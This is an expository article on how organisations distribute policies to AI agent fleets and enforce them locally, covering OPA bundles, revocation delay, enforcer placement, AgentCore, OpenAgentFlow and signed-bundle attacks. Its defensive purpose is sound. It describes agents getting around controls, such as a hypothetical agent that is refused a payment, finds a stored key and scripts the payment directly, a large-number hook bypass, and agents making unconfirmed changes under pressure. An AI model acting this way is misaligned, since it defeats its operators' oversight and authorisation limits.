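# Central policy distribution and local enforcement for fleets of AI agents

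## How central rules and local decisions fit together

Central policy distribution with local enforcement is a way for an organisation to control many AI agents. One central party writes the rules. Software near each agent keeps a copy and uses it to allow or refuse what the agent tries to do, without consulting the centre each time. Network engineers and security teams developed this method for routers, company databases and web services long before there were AI agents to control, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

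An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, such as a file to read or an invoice to pay. Ordinary software runs the call and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. The tool call is a convenient place to intervene because nothing has happened until the software runs it. Running it may have an effect, meaning a lasting change such as a payment or a deleted file, which a new rule cannot undo.

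A hypothetical company runs 2,000 agents, each making two tool calls a second. Of the 4,000 calls they make together each second, one in 100, or 40, goes to a payment tool. The company discovers that the tool is sending money to the wrong accounts and orders it blocked. Until the block takes effect everywhere, up to 40 payment calls still go through every second.

### The policy authority, the enforcer and the reports

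The policy authority is the central party that writes, signs and publishes the rules. A fleet is all the agents subject to one policy authority, whether they run on staff laptops or in a data centre.

The enforcer is the component near an agent that decides whether an action may go ahead and blocks it if not. Engineers often build the deciding and the blocking as separate pieces, and "enforcer" here means both together. Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used open-source policy engine, only decides. A program sends OPA a query before acting, OPA evaluates its rules and returns an answer, and the program has to honour it. Open Policy Agent's *Philosophy* argues that this split lets the people responsible for policy read, change and version the rules without touching the software that the rules govern. The weakness is that a "deny" blocks nothing if the calling program ignores it. How easily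 an agent can get around the two pieces depends on where they sit.

Enforcers send reports back to the centre, recording what each one decided and under which version of the rules. Without these reports, the policy authority has no way to check whether the rules it has published are the ones in force.

### One rule change from start to finish

In the example, an administrator writes a rule that denies every call to the payment tool. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* describes the next steps. A build command packs the rules, and any data they depend on, into a single versioned package called a policy bundle. The same command can sign the bundle, so that an enforcer can check who published it and that nobody has altered it since. The administrator then puts the bundle on a web server.

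Enforcers fetch the bundle by polling the server at intervals for a newer version. OPA's sample configuration sets the interval at 10 to 20 seconds. At 20 seconds, up to 800 payment calls could go through before the last enforcer detects the block. The server can also hold each request open until it has something new to send, which reduces both the traffic and the wait.

When the bundle arrives, OPA verifies the signature with a key that it received by a separate route and checks each file against the signed list of contents. If everything matches, the new rules replace the old ones in memory immediately, without a restart. If any check fails, OPA keeps its current bundle and reports the failure. This is usually the right behaviour, because a forged bundle cannot replace good rules. But if somebody uses the wrong key to sign a bundle that blocks payments in an emergency, payments continue,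 and the only sign of trouble at the centre is an error report.

Suppose the checks pass and an agent then issues its next payment call. The software around the agent passes the details to the engine, which returns a refusal, and the call never reaches the payment tool.

The enforcer then reports what it did. A sample record in Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* identifies the engine and gives the revision of the bundle in force, the input, the result and the time. The revision matters most to the company, because a record from five past three that still carries the morning's revision proves that the enforcer had not yet loaded the block. A missing record is much weaker evidence. OPA uploads records in batches and drops some if they exceed a rate limit that the operator can set, so an enforcer that has sent no records may just have a backlog.

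OPA's maintainers call the resulting state "eventually consistent", meaning that the copies converge but may differ at any given moment. An enforcer that has not caught up applies stale policy, meaning rules that the policy authority has already replaced. Revocation is the withdrawal of a permission, a credential or a bundle before it would have expired. Revocation latency is the time from the decision to revoke until the last enforcer stops accepting the withdrawn item, so it includes the minutes people spend drafting and approving the rule. If every agent has its own enforcer and 1,999 of them have received the block, the last one still lets through a payment call about every 50 seconds.

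That last enforcer may have lost its connection. When an enforcer cannot obtain or check the current rules, it can fail open (allow actions) or fail closed (refuse them). This choice arises as early as the first start-up. Narkar (2019) pointed out in *OPA security self-assessment* that OPA starts with no rules, and recommended that the calling program fail closed whenever OPA returns anything other than a normal response. OPA can also save its latest bundle to disk, so an enforcer that has run before can start from that copy if the server is unreachable. How safe this is depends on what the saved rules permit, which in the example includes payments.

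### Three designs and what they cost

Delivering rules in advance is one of three common designs. The enforcer can instead query the centre about every call, or the agent can carry its permissions in a credential.

Querying the centre gives the freshest answer. Once the administrator changes the rule there, the new rule applies to the next payment call. But every call has to wait for a trip across the network. If the trip takes 50 milliseconds, an agent making two calls a second spends a tenth of its time waiting for permission, and the centre has to answer 4,000 queries a second continuously. When the centre or the network fails, no call gets an answer and the whole fleet either halts or runs unchecked. Open Policy Agent's *External Data*, which covers the facts that rules depend on as well as the rules themselves, describes the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Data fetched during each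 decision are "perfectly fresh", but a slow or broken source can leave OPA unable to decide. Operators can reduce these problems by caching the answers, though cached answers are less fresh.

When rules are delivered beforehand, the enforcer decides using the copy it holds in memory. Narkar says an engine on the same machine as the software it serves "shares fate" with that software, because it goes down when the machine does and can keep deciding during a network fault elsewhere. However, its copy can be out of date, and the delays along the route add up. In an example from Open Policy Agent, a central server copies data from their source every five minutes and the engines fetch a new bundle every two, so an engine can be seven minutes behind. If the company kept its list of blocked tools in a database that fed the bundles on that schedule, as many as 16,800 payment calls could still go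 through after the order to block them.

The third option is to write the permissions into the credential. When an agent logs in, it receives a signed token that lists what it may do, and whoever checks a later call needs only the token and a key to verify it. These checks are quick, and they work through an outage for as long as the token lasts. But permissions are usually slowest to change under this option, because the agent keeps its old ones until it collects a new token. If tokens last an hour, the fleet could make up to 144,000 payment calls after the order. Shorter lifetimes reduce that number, but agents must then return to the issuer more often and lose access sooner if it is down. OPA can also check with a remote service whether a token is still good, but doing so on every decision removes most of the credential's advantage, and OPA's maintainers say that anyone who does this should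 consider querying the authentication system directly.

| Design | Delay on each call | If the centre is unreachable | When a change takes hold | Payment calls after the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the centre every time | A network round trip | No decisions | At the next call | Only those already approved |
| Decide from delivered rules | Local evaluation | Decisions continue on the last rules received | At the next delivery | Up to 800, polling every 20 seconds |
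| Carry permissions in a credential | Local check of the token | Decisions continue until the token expires | At the next token | Up to 144,000, with one-hour tokens |

The last column starts once the new rule is in place at the centre and assumes that every enforcer stays in contact.

An organisation can mix the designs. ServiceNow, a business software company, says that in the September 2026 release of its AI Control Tower, customers write policies once, the product pushes them as bundles to every enforcement point, and each point evaluates them locally. Only conditions that need shared context go back to the centre. A spending limit for the whole fleet would be such a condition, since no single enforcement point has a record of what the others have allowed. The example company could decide 3,960 calls a second locally and send only the 40 payment calls to the centre. An outage at the centre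 would then stop payments but not other work, which is probably what the company's finance department would choose. ServiceNow also delivers its kill switch as a policy, through the same mechanism as all the others. This keeps the audit trail in one place, but a stop order then depends on the ordinary delivery path, and ServiceNow's description doesn't state how long delivery takes.

### Where the separation comes from

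The split between deciding and enforcing goes back at least to managing network traffic. *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000), which covered routers that reserve bandwidth, distinguished the policy decision point, where the system makes a decision, from the policy enforcement point, where it carries the decision out. The router would normally query a remote server, but both points could also be on the same router. The paper identified the two difficulties that now occupy designers of agent fleets. Not every router should have to contact a remote decision point, because delays could grow long as a request travelled from hop to hop, and the system had to recover when a network fault cut the two points off from each other. A year later, *Terminology for Policy-Based Management* (Westerinen, 2001) called querying another component "outsourced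 policy" and configuring the device in advance "provisioned policy", and noted that working systems may combine them.

XACML, a language for access rules, brought the idea to company software. The standards body OASIS published version 1.0 in February 2003. It was designed for companies that configured every enforcement point separately, which made policy changes expensive and unreliable and left nobody able to see all the policies in force. XACML added a policy administration point, which creates the rules and makes them available to the decision point. In the terms used here, the policy authority takes the administration role and the enforcer combines decision and enforcement. Even version 3.0 doesn't specify how to distribute rules, so two systems could interpret a rule the same way while one of them ran last month's copy.

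*Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207), published in 2020 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts the decision and enforcement points. Zero trust means that a request isn't trusted just because it comes from inside the company's network. NIST divides the decision point into a policy engine, which decides, and a policy administrator, which carries out the decision by telling enforcement points to open or close a connection. These instructions travel on a control plane, a channel separate from the application's own data, and activity logs flow back to inform later decisions. In NIST's typical scenario, a laptop forwards its request to the administrator and, once approved, opens a session with the resource. Approving access by session is sensible for a person reading a personnel database, but an agent in the example makes 7,200 tool calls in an hour-long session,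 so approving the session determines very little about which individual calls should be allowed.

OPA puts the decision point next to the software that requests decisions. Narkar reported in 2019 that Netflix and Capital One were running it in production. According to Open Policy Agent's *OPA Management APIs and Architecture*, OPA has interfaces for fetching bundles and returning logs but no ready-made control plane. An organisation that adopts OPA still has to build or buy its policy authority. Products such as ServiceNow's include both a decision point and a policy authority.

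### Why a short delay costs more with agents

Companies have tolerated slow revocation for decades. If a dismissed employee's access lasts an extra minute, the employee can perform only about 60 operations, at one request a second, according to *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026). Parakhin, an engineer at the identity company Okta, also simulated a sales agent that performs 100 operations per tick, the simulation's unit of time, with a credential that lasts 60 ticks. The agent completed 6,000 unauthorised operations after revocation. Broadcasting the revocation immediately still allowed 500, because the message took five ticks to arrive. These results are simple multiplication (100 times 60 and 100 times five), not measurements of a deployed system, but they show why a credential lifetime that suits a person may not suit software.

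The agents in the running example are far slower than Parakhin's. Each makes 120 calls a minute, of which one or two are payments, and an accounts clerk could match that payment rate. The damage comes from having 2,000 agents under the same rules, which together make 2,400 payment calls a minute. Clerks also talk to each other, and one who hears that the payment system is misdirecting money will usually stop using it before the IT department changes any permissions, whereas an agent that hasn't been told will carry on.

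Delegation makes the count harder to keep, because an agent can start helper agents within seconds and give them some of its authority. If each of the 2,000 agents started one helper that worked at the same pace, the fleet would make 80 payment calls a second. Withdrawing the first agent's credential would not by itself cancel its helper's. According to Parakhin, the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, calls revocation "largely unsolved" where agents have passed on narrowed permissions without contacting the issuer. When Parakhin simulated a compromised payment agent at the head of a three-level chain, an average of about 15 unauthorised operations got through while the revocation spread, even with immediate broadcast. That run had ten agents, the most in any of the simulations, so it is weak evidence about a fleet of thousands.

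Enforcing the company's order is easier than withdrawing one agent's authority. The order's rule names the payment tool, so it applies whether a helper agent or its parent makes the call, as long as the call passes through an enforcer that has received the new bundle.

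## Choosing where the enforcer sits

An enforcer can block only the calls that reach it, so where a company puts it determines which rules the company can apply. Security engineers judge a position against an old standard, the reference monitor, which is a check that covers every route to what it protects, that the programs it controls cannot alter, and that is simple enough to verify. The first condition is the hardest to meet with agents, because an agent that can run programs can usually reach the same file or service in several ways.

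### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enforcement

The easiest place to put a rule is the prompt, the text that the model reads as it works. The example company could add "make no payments today" to the prompts of all 2,000 agents. But the model reads that sentence in the same input as web pages, emails and tool results, which can contain instructions of their own. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants text in this input to steer an agent away from its orders. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which includes tests of three command-line coding agents, concludes that planted text can override a rule in the prompt no matter how carefully the company words it.

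The rule can also fail without an attacker. *Concordat* (2026) describes tests of a customer-service agent whose instructions required a customer's confirmation before any change. The agent always complied with cooperative customers. When customers pressured it, it made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs with Anthropic's Haiku model and in 13 of 50 tasks with OpenAI's gpt-4.1. A second version of the agent ran inside software that withheld the tools for making changes until the customer agreed, and it never made an unconfirmed change. Neither model is among the strongest of 2026, and a stronger one may comply more often. The benchmark's ordinary score didn't reveal the violations because it counted only outcomes. A company that relied on that score could easily believe its prompt was working.

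The enforcer's own rules need the same protection. If an agent can write to the file or process that holds them, anything that steers the agent can also change the rules. For example, a coding agent with permission to edit its user's files can delete a rule from a settings file. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents an enforcer that runs in a separate process from the model, where the agent cannot modify the rules. Signing the policy bundle doesn't remove the need for this separation, because a signature cannot stop a program from editing the loaded copy or switching the enforcer off.

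### What an enforcer can observe from each position

Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, ran one policy at four positions in Oathpost, a control system that Shaw built. The table gives the median time per decision at each position and adds two positions that Shaw did not test. The timings all come from one laptop and include a database write for every decision, so the differences between positions are more informative than the totals.

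| Position | What the enforcer can observe | What it misses | Who can alter it | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own program | Each wrapped tool call and its inputs | Actions outside the wrapper | The agent's developers, and any code in the same process | 39.5 ms |
| The client application | The tool name and inputs that the application reports | What a command does once it starts | Whoever controls the application's settings | 43.9 ms |
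| The operating system or sandbox | Files, programs and network connections | The purpose of an action | The machine's administrator | Not tested |
| A network proxy | The destination and any readable content | Actions that stay on the machine | The network's administrators | 54.7 ms |
| A tool gateway | The caller, the tool and its inputs | Calls that take another route | The team that runs the gateway | 91.8 ms |
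| The receiving service | The request, its credential and the service's own records | The agent's task, and often the person behind it | The service's owner | Not tested |

An enforcer inside the agent's own program is a wrapper around each tool function. It is fast and receives every input, but other code in the program can bypass it by calling the function directly. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) includes a checker that searches source code for these direct calls, but it cannot find calls that the program assembles while running or calls inside third-party libraries.

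A person runs an agent through a client application, such as Claude Code or Codex. Many of these applications offer a hook, which runs the company's check before each tool call. A hook can refuse the command "run this script", but once it allows the command, it cannot control what the script does. *ActPlane* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of checks on tool calls, since a program that the tool starts can act without making another call.

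The operating system does control what that script can do. Its kernel, the core that opens files and makes network connections for every program, can refuse either operation. A sandbox uses such controls to confine a program to certain files and addresses. But when the kernel receives a request to connect to an address, the request doesn't show whether the agent is fetching an invoice or paying it. Tigera, a company that sells controls at both levels, argues in *Multi-Layer Policy for Securing AI Agents* that companies need a gateway to decide who may do what, and a kernel check to limit what a program does with a credential once it has one.

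A tool gateway is a server that an agent's tool calls pass through. Many gateways use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. One team can run the gateway for a whole fleet, away from the machines the agents can modify. Shaw's gateway took 52 milliseconds longer per decision than the wrapper, even with everything on the same laptop. An agent making two calls a second would spend about 18% of its time waiting for the gateway, compared with 8% for the wrapper.

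The service that receives a request is the last place to refuse it, and a check there covers every route to that service without adding a network trip. But the service often lacks context. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the person who requested a task, the agent that chose the action and the software that holds the credential may all be different. A bank that receives a valid company credential cannot tell which employee wanted the payment unless the company passes that information along.

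When a policy authority sends one bundle to several kinds of enforcer, each should make the same decisions from it. Shaw tested this with 1,546 cases. In 1,865 comparisons per run, the gateway, proxy and hook gave the same answer as the wrapper whenever they could pass a case to the decision engine, except for a serious defect in the hook. If an input contained a whole number of 2^53 (about nine quadrillion) or more, the hook failed to process it and never consulted the engine. Under the default settings, the hook then returned no verdict, and the call continued to the coding agent's own permission check. An agent could therefore avoid the company's policy by adding one very large number to a call.

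Rules about destinations also failed, but less visibly. When a call reaches the engine without a destination, the engine treats the rule as "not applicable" and allows the call. A company that puts a list of approved destinations behind an MCP gateway therefore has no control over destinations unless it also configures the gateway with the destination each tool uses.

### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, step by step

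AgentCore, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running agents, places the enforcer at a gateway between the agents and their tools. AWS announced the general release of AgentCore's policy feature in March 2026, in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*.

An administrator first writes rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language. An example rule in AWS's *Policy Overview* permits a user named "refund-agent" to process refunds below $500. The administrator can also describe a rule in English and have a model draft the Cedar version. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, software based on mathematical logic checks the draft for mistakes, such as a condition that no request could meet.

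The administrator then attaches the rules to one or more gateways. From that point, a gateway in enforcing mode refuses everything that no rule permits. When an agent asks which tools are available, the gateway leaves out any that the rules never permit. This keeps the model from attempting calls that can't succeed, although a call to a listed tool may still fail on particular inputs.

Suppose the agent now requests a refund of $450. The gateway takes the user's identity from a signed token, and the tool and amount from the call. The model cannot invent the identity, which comes from the company's login system, but it does choose the amount, so the rule needs a limit. Cedar compares the request with every rule, and one matching prohibition overrides any number of permissions. Here the permission matches and no prohibition does, so the refund goes ahead.

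A request for a $600 refund would fail. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* shows that the agent receives an error message instead of the tool's result. The model may then stop, or it may request two $300 refunds, each of which the rule permits.

AgentCore has a second kind of rule for this, which depends on earlier calls in the same session and can keep a running total under a budget. But AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that the caller supplies the session identifier and that a new session restarts the count. So the company has to generate the identifier in software that the agent cannot influence. Changing one of these rules also ends the sessions in progress under the same set of rules, so an urgent change could interrupt a large part of the fleet.

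Another limitation is that the gateway checks only tool calls within MCP. It always lets through requests for prompts and for resources (documents or data that a server offers to agents). A company that wants to restrict a confidential file therefore has to make sure that no server offers it as a resource.

### OpenAgentFlow's four stages

AgentCore's basic rules judge each request separately. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAgentFlow*, designed an enforcer for cases where the danger lies in a sequence of calls, possibly by several agents. Their system, published in September 2026, converts every pending action into a common record, whether it is a tap on a phone screen or a tool call. The record includes the agent, the target and the content. A shared enforcer then checks it in up to four stages:

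1. Fixed rules look for forbidden targets, tools outside the agent's role, and high-impact operations such as payments. They can settle the matter or require a review.
2. A search of the content looks for sensitive patterns and for values that the enforcer recorded earlier in the session. If one agent looks up a phone number and another tries to write it into a calendar, the enforcer can refuse, even though the second agent never disclosed where the number came from.
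3. A small language model assesses the meaning of actions that remain unresolved.
4. A larger model decides the cases that the small one passes up or that the first stage marked for review.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on two sets of cases they wrote, on a public benchmark of recorded agent steps called AgentDojo-Traj, and on live tasks in an Android phone emulator.

| Test | Size | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe actions refused |
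|---|---|---|---|
| General suite | 300 cases | 95.4% | 7.8% |
| Threat suite | 200 cases | 96.1% | 6.4% |
| AgentDojo-Traj | 1,220 cases | 96.6% | 2.0% |
| Android emulator | 98 runs | 82.5% | 3.5% |

The general suite's rates depend heavily on how many hard cases it contains. Chen and colleagues included ten disguised leaks, and the first two stages missed ten leaks in total. They also included ten harmless values that look sensitive, such as order numbers, and the system refused all ten but none of the 112 ordinary safe actions. A company whose staff handle many order numbers could see far more false refusals than 7.8%. The suite also provides no evidence about how well prompt instructions work. They blocked nothing because the test forwarded every action in that condition.

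AgentDojo-Traj is a better test of judgement because other researchers wrote the cases. The first three stages decided 718 of the 1,220 actions and sent the other 502 to the larger model, Qwen3.8-27B. Those 502 included 346 of the 352 unsafe actions. When the same model judged all 1,220 actions without the earlier stages, it blocked slightly more of the unsafe ones (98.6%) but refused 11.4% of the safe ones. Most of the benefit of the stages was therefore that fewer safe actions were refused.

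The first fixed stage took less than 0.1 milliseconds for 99% of the actions it decided, and the second took less than 0.5 milliseconds for 99% of its own. Chen and colleagues give no time for the larger model, but a rival system in their tests that consulted GPT-4o averaged 1.2 seconds per decision. If the example fleet sent the same share of its 4,000 calls a second to a model, the model would need to make about 1,650 judgements a second. At 1.2 seconds per judgement, the agents could not keep making two calls a second.

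### Fixed rules and a model's judgement

A fixed rule works when the request contains the facts needed to decide, such as the tool's name, the amount, the recipient's account and the number of earlier calls. Some rules that appear to need judgement don't need it if the enforcer keeps a record. For example, AWS describes a rule that permits a transfer only to an account the agent has looked up within the past hour.

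Other rules depend on meaning that no field records, such as whether an email reveals a trade secret in paraphrase or whether a purchase is what the user had in mind. An enforcer can use a model to check these rules. AWS added this option to AgentCore in June 2026, according to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*. The model scores the content, for example for signs of prompt injection, and the rule compares the score with a threshold.

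Using such a score makes decisions less predictable. AWS says that Cedar always gives the same decision for identical requests. But when Jinno (2026), in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, sent the same violent threat in Japanese four times through a rule that used a score, the gateway blocked it only three times. Four attempts are too few to establish a rate. If each attempt had a one-in-four chance of success, though, an agent that tried three times would have a 58% chance of getting through at least once, and a fleet of 2,000 agents makes many attempts.

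The choice of model matters even more. Chen and colleagues gave the same 502 difficult cases to three models, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. Qwen3.8-27B refused 10.9% of the safe actions, Gemini 3 Flash 45.5% and GPT-4o 60.3%. Replacing one model with another would in effect change the policy, even if nobody edited a rule. The policy authority should therefore specify the model version and the threshold in the bundle, along with the rules.

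Reusing verdicts makes decisions more consistent within one agent's work. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes an enforcer that uses a fixed list to decide common operating-system requests, sends the rest to a model, and reuses each verdict until the run ends. Two agents could still receive different verdicts on the same request, and a mistaken approval would last for the rest of the run. A model that judges requests also reads text the agent wrote, so an attacker who controls the agent can try to influence the model's verdicts.

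These weaknesses are a reason to limit what the model can decide. If the model can only add refusals to those the fixed rules already make, an erratic verdict may interrupt legitimate work but cannot authorise a payment that a fixed rule forbids. Cedar makes this easy because a prohibition always overrides a permission.

### A payment by an unlisted route

The example company has blocked its payment tool. Suppose an agent tries to use the tool to pay an overdue invoice and is refused. It then finds a key for the payment provider in a configuration file and writes a script that sends the payment directly.

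The wrapper and the hook receive a request to run a script, and the rule about the payment tool doesn't match it. A rule that searched commands for the provider's address would catch a crude attempt, but not a script that reads the address from a file. The gateway receives nothing, so its log ends with the refusal.

A sandbox that permits only approved destinations would stop the script. *Stop Means Stop* demonstrates a strict version, in which the kernel refuses every network connection from a tool except one to the enforcer. A looser sandbox would fail if it had to allow the provider's address so that agents could fetch invoices, because the kernel can't distinguish fetching from paying. A network proxy could distinguish them if it could read the encrypted request.

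The provider can refuse the payment whichever way it arrives. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) proposes a design in which the receiving systems reject any change without a central broker's credential. If the gateway held the only key that could make payments, the agent could not pay with the key in the configuration file.

A different unlisted route would defeat most of these measures. Suppose the company's accounting tool has a "close invoice" function that also pays the supplier. The call passes through the gateway under an approved name, the sandbox observes an approved connection, and the accounting service sends the payment from its own servers with its own key. OpenAgentFlow's later stages might recognise the call as a payment, but the company could not count on it. To reliably stop payments, the company would need a list of every credential that can move its money, including those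 that other companies' software holds on its behalf.

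## Packaging, signing and checking the rules

The example company's 2,000 enforcers download their rules from a web server. Anyone who could replace the file on that server, or alter it in transit, could lift the block on the payment tool. Each enforcer therefore has to check a policy bundle before loading it, using information received by another route.

### What a signature proves

A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the commonly used SHA-256. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash, so a hash identifies a file's exact contents. A digital signature ties those contents to a publisher, who computes the signature with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it.

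A valid signature on a bundle proves that someone with the private key signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The signer is normally the company, but could be a thief who copied the key. The signature doesn't prove that the rules are good, since the company can sign a rule with a misplaced decimal point. It also doesn't prove that the bundle is the newest, because an old bundle's signature remains valid after the company replaces the rules.

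OPA's bundle signing has this gap. The signature can include the time of signing, but Open Policy Agent describes that field as informational, and OPA ignores it during verification. When OPA checks a signed bundle, it also doesn't compare the bundle's revision with the one in force. Somebody who controlled the bundle server could therefore put Monday's bundle back without needing a key, because that bundle already carries the company's signature. The enforcers would install it, and payments would resume.

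In the code of Docs.rs' *agentkernel 0.18.1*, a program for running coding agents in isolated virtual machines, the signature covers the version number and expiry date as well as the rules, so nobody can change the date without invalidating the signature. The checking function rejects a bundle that has expired or falls below a minimum version. But a bundle without an expiry date never expires, and the function skips the version check if the calling program supplies no minimum.

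### The checks in Microsoft's design record 0029

*ADR 0029*, a Microsoft architecture decision record dated 29 May 2026, proposes a much longer list of checks for the Agent Governance Toolkit, the company's open-source software for controlling agents. At the time, the toolkit loaded any rule file that was valid YAML, a common text format for settings, without checking who had written it. Anyone who could write to the rules folder could change the rules for every agent that used that folder. The proposal would replace this with signed bundles and a 17-step procedure that runs before each load.

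Suppose the company publishes version 1.3.0 of its payment rules, which contains the block. The bundle includes a manifest, which gives the publisher, the bundle's name and version, the creation time and the SHA-256 hash of every policy file. The publisher signs only the manifest, but this also protects the policy files. If somebody edits a rule, the file no longer matches its hash in the manifest, and if they correct the hash, the manifest no longer matches the signature. The enforcer hashes the files exactly as they arrive, before interpreting them, because two programs can read the same YAML differently. It also refuses archives that contain links to other files or files not listed in the manifest, and archives over a size limit, which is 10 mebibytes by default.

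The enforcer then looks up the publisher in its trust root, the local list of publishers and keys whose signatures it accepts. The list starts empty, so no bundle loads until an operator adds a publisher. Each entry contains pins, which are hashes of the public keys the operator has approved. The enforcer also fetches the publisher's current keys, normally from the publisher's website. The key that signed the bundle must be among them and must also match a pin, so an attacker who took over the website could not introduce a new key.

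The entry also sets a minimum version. If the minimum is 1.3.0, the enforcer refuses version 1.2.0 even though the company signed it.

A publisher's entry can also limit the kinds of rule that publisher may write. In Microsoft's sample trust root, the company's own publisher may write refusals and cost limits but not rules about outgoing network traffic. The manifest declares which kinds the bundle contains, but the enforcer works out its own list from the rules themselves. Microsoft calls this list the effective or derived capabilities. If the enforcer finds a section it cannot classify, it refuses the whole bundle unless the operator has allowed unknown sections. The check does not assess the quality of the rules.

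By default, the bundle must also appear in a transparency log, a list that can be added to but whose existing entries can't be changed or removed without detection. The log hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash represents the whole list. The log's operator signs that hash. To prove that an entry is present, the log supplies only the neighbouring hashes along the path from that entry to the final hash, about 25 in a log of 19 million entries.

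Under the proposal, the log or the software that installs bundles must reject a second bundle with the same publisher, name and version but different contents. This would prevent a publisher from quietly giving one customer a different version 1.3.0. The enforcer also searches the log for an entry revoking the bundle.

Finally, the enforcer checks the bundle's hash against the installation's lockfile, which lists the hash of each bundle the enforcer may load. Two machines with the same lockfile load identical rules, even if somebody has since moved a label such as "1.3.0" to another file. The enforcer runs the same checks on any bundles that this one depends on. It then combines the rules and records the hash, the key and the log position in its audit trail. Developers can run the same checks at build time to catch a missing lockfile entry before it stops an agent in production.

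If any step fails, the enforcer does not load the rules, and there is no option to warn and continue. The proposal doesn't specify whether a running enforcer then keeps its previous rules, as OPA does, or stops.

The lockfile also slows urgent changes. An enforcer whose lockfile specifies version 1.2.0 will not load 1.3.0. To block payments, the company would have to sign the new bundle, log it, produce a new lockfile and deliver that lockfile to every machine. The trust root file needs protection too, because an agent that could edit it could add its own publisher. Microsoft leaves this protection to the operating system or the tool that delivers the company's settings, and lists a signed trust root as later work. Until then, the enforcer would log a hash of the trust root file at every start, so that someone could notice a change.

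Microsoft does not appear to have adopted the proposal. In early June 2026, Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records*, the index of the toolkit's design decisions, listed 0029 as "proposed" rather than "accepted", the label for implemented decisions. The same month, Microsoft released a preview of a new policy layer that works differently. According to PyPI's *agt-policies*, it finds rule files in folders, merges them, and stores the result outside the agent's working folder so that the agent can't overwrite it. The description doesn't mention signed bundles. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, which defines the rule format, allows one set of rules to extend another from a web address, but it doesn't mention a signature check either. A secure web connection would protect the file in transit but not from changes made on the server.

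### Rollback, freeze and mix-and-match attacks

An old software update, like an old policy bundle, can still carry a valid signature. The Update Framework (TUF) is a specification for delivering updates safely. Its developers began work in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF is still in use. Petrov (2026), writing for the policy engine Kyverno, explains how to run a TUF repository that supplies trust roots to software that checks signatures.

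TUF defines three attacks that work without a stolen key:

- In a rollback attack, the attacker supplies files older than those the client has already seen. The enforcers have loaded the payment block, and the attacker gives them Monday's bundle again.
- In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps supplying the files that the client already has. The enforcers never learn that the company has published a block.
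- In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker combines files that were never current together. The enforcers receive Friday's payment rules with Monday's list of forbidden accounts.

TUF prevents them with four small signed files that accompany the bundles. The root file lists the keys that may sign the other three. The targets file lists the hash and size of each bundle, and a large organisation can have several targets files with different signers. The snapshot file lists the current version of every targets file. The timestamp file gives the version and hash of the current snapshot. An enforcer that polls for updates downloads the timestamp file first, and if nothing has changed, it doesn't need to download anything else.

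| Attack | TUF field that stops it | What the client does | Nearest check in 0029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The version number in each file | Refuses a lower number than the one it holds | Minimum version and lockfile |
| Freeze | The expiry date in the timestamp file | Reports a possible freeze once the date has passed | Maximum age of a bundle |
| Mix-and-match | The versions in the snapshot, and the snapshot's hash in the timestamp | Refuses files that don't match the list | Exact hashes in the manifest and lockfile |

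The version check needs a saved version number from an earlier run. An enforcer that starts in a new container with nothing saved has no higher number to compare with Monday's files. An attacker could give it the complete Monday set, and it would accept the set until Monday's timestamp expired. Such starts may be common, because companies constantly start and discard agents. The minimum version in 0029 handles this case better because it arrives with the machine's settings and works at the first start, but somebody has to raise it after every important release.

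A freeze attack passes the version check because the attacker sends nothing older than what the enforcer already holds. The enforcer can detect it only by checking the expiry date. *Security*, from The Update Framework (TUF), states, "Trust should expire if it is not renewed." An attacker can hide an update only until the current timestamp expires, so TUF gives the timestamp a short life.

Giving every file a short life would be impractical because TUF is designed for the root and targets keys to be kept offline, and someone would have to retrieve them for each renewal. The timestamp file is tiny, and an automated service can renew it with a key kept online. Someone who stole that key could prolong a freeze until the snapshot expired but could not sign new rules. *PEP 458* planned a similar separation for PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, so that an attacker would have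 to steal several keys stored in different places.

The files in a repository run by Thomson Reuters (2026) had typical lifetimes. On 9 June, the timestamp had a week left, the snapshot had nine days, and the root and targets files had almost a year. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Updating The Update Framework metadata files* uses a ten-day timestamp in its example. These periods suit software that people update every few weeks. In the example fleet, a week-long freeze would let through about 24 million payment calls. A one-hour timestamp would limit the number to 144,000, and a one-minute timestamp to 2,400. But if the signing service failed for longer than a minute, one-minute timestamps would soon expire on all 2,000 enforcers. TUF requires clients to stop trusting an expired file and leaves the next step to the software that uses TUF, so the company would have to decide whether its agents keep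 working.

The expiry date limits how long a client can miss a change, but a client should check for changes much more often. Up to version 1.6.2, clients from Sigstore, a project that provides tools for signing software, looked for a new timestamp only when the saved one expired, about once a week. A Sigstore maintainer confirmed that such a client would not learn that the project had replaced a compromised key until its saved timestamp expired. The developers chose this design because users did not want constant updates.

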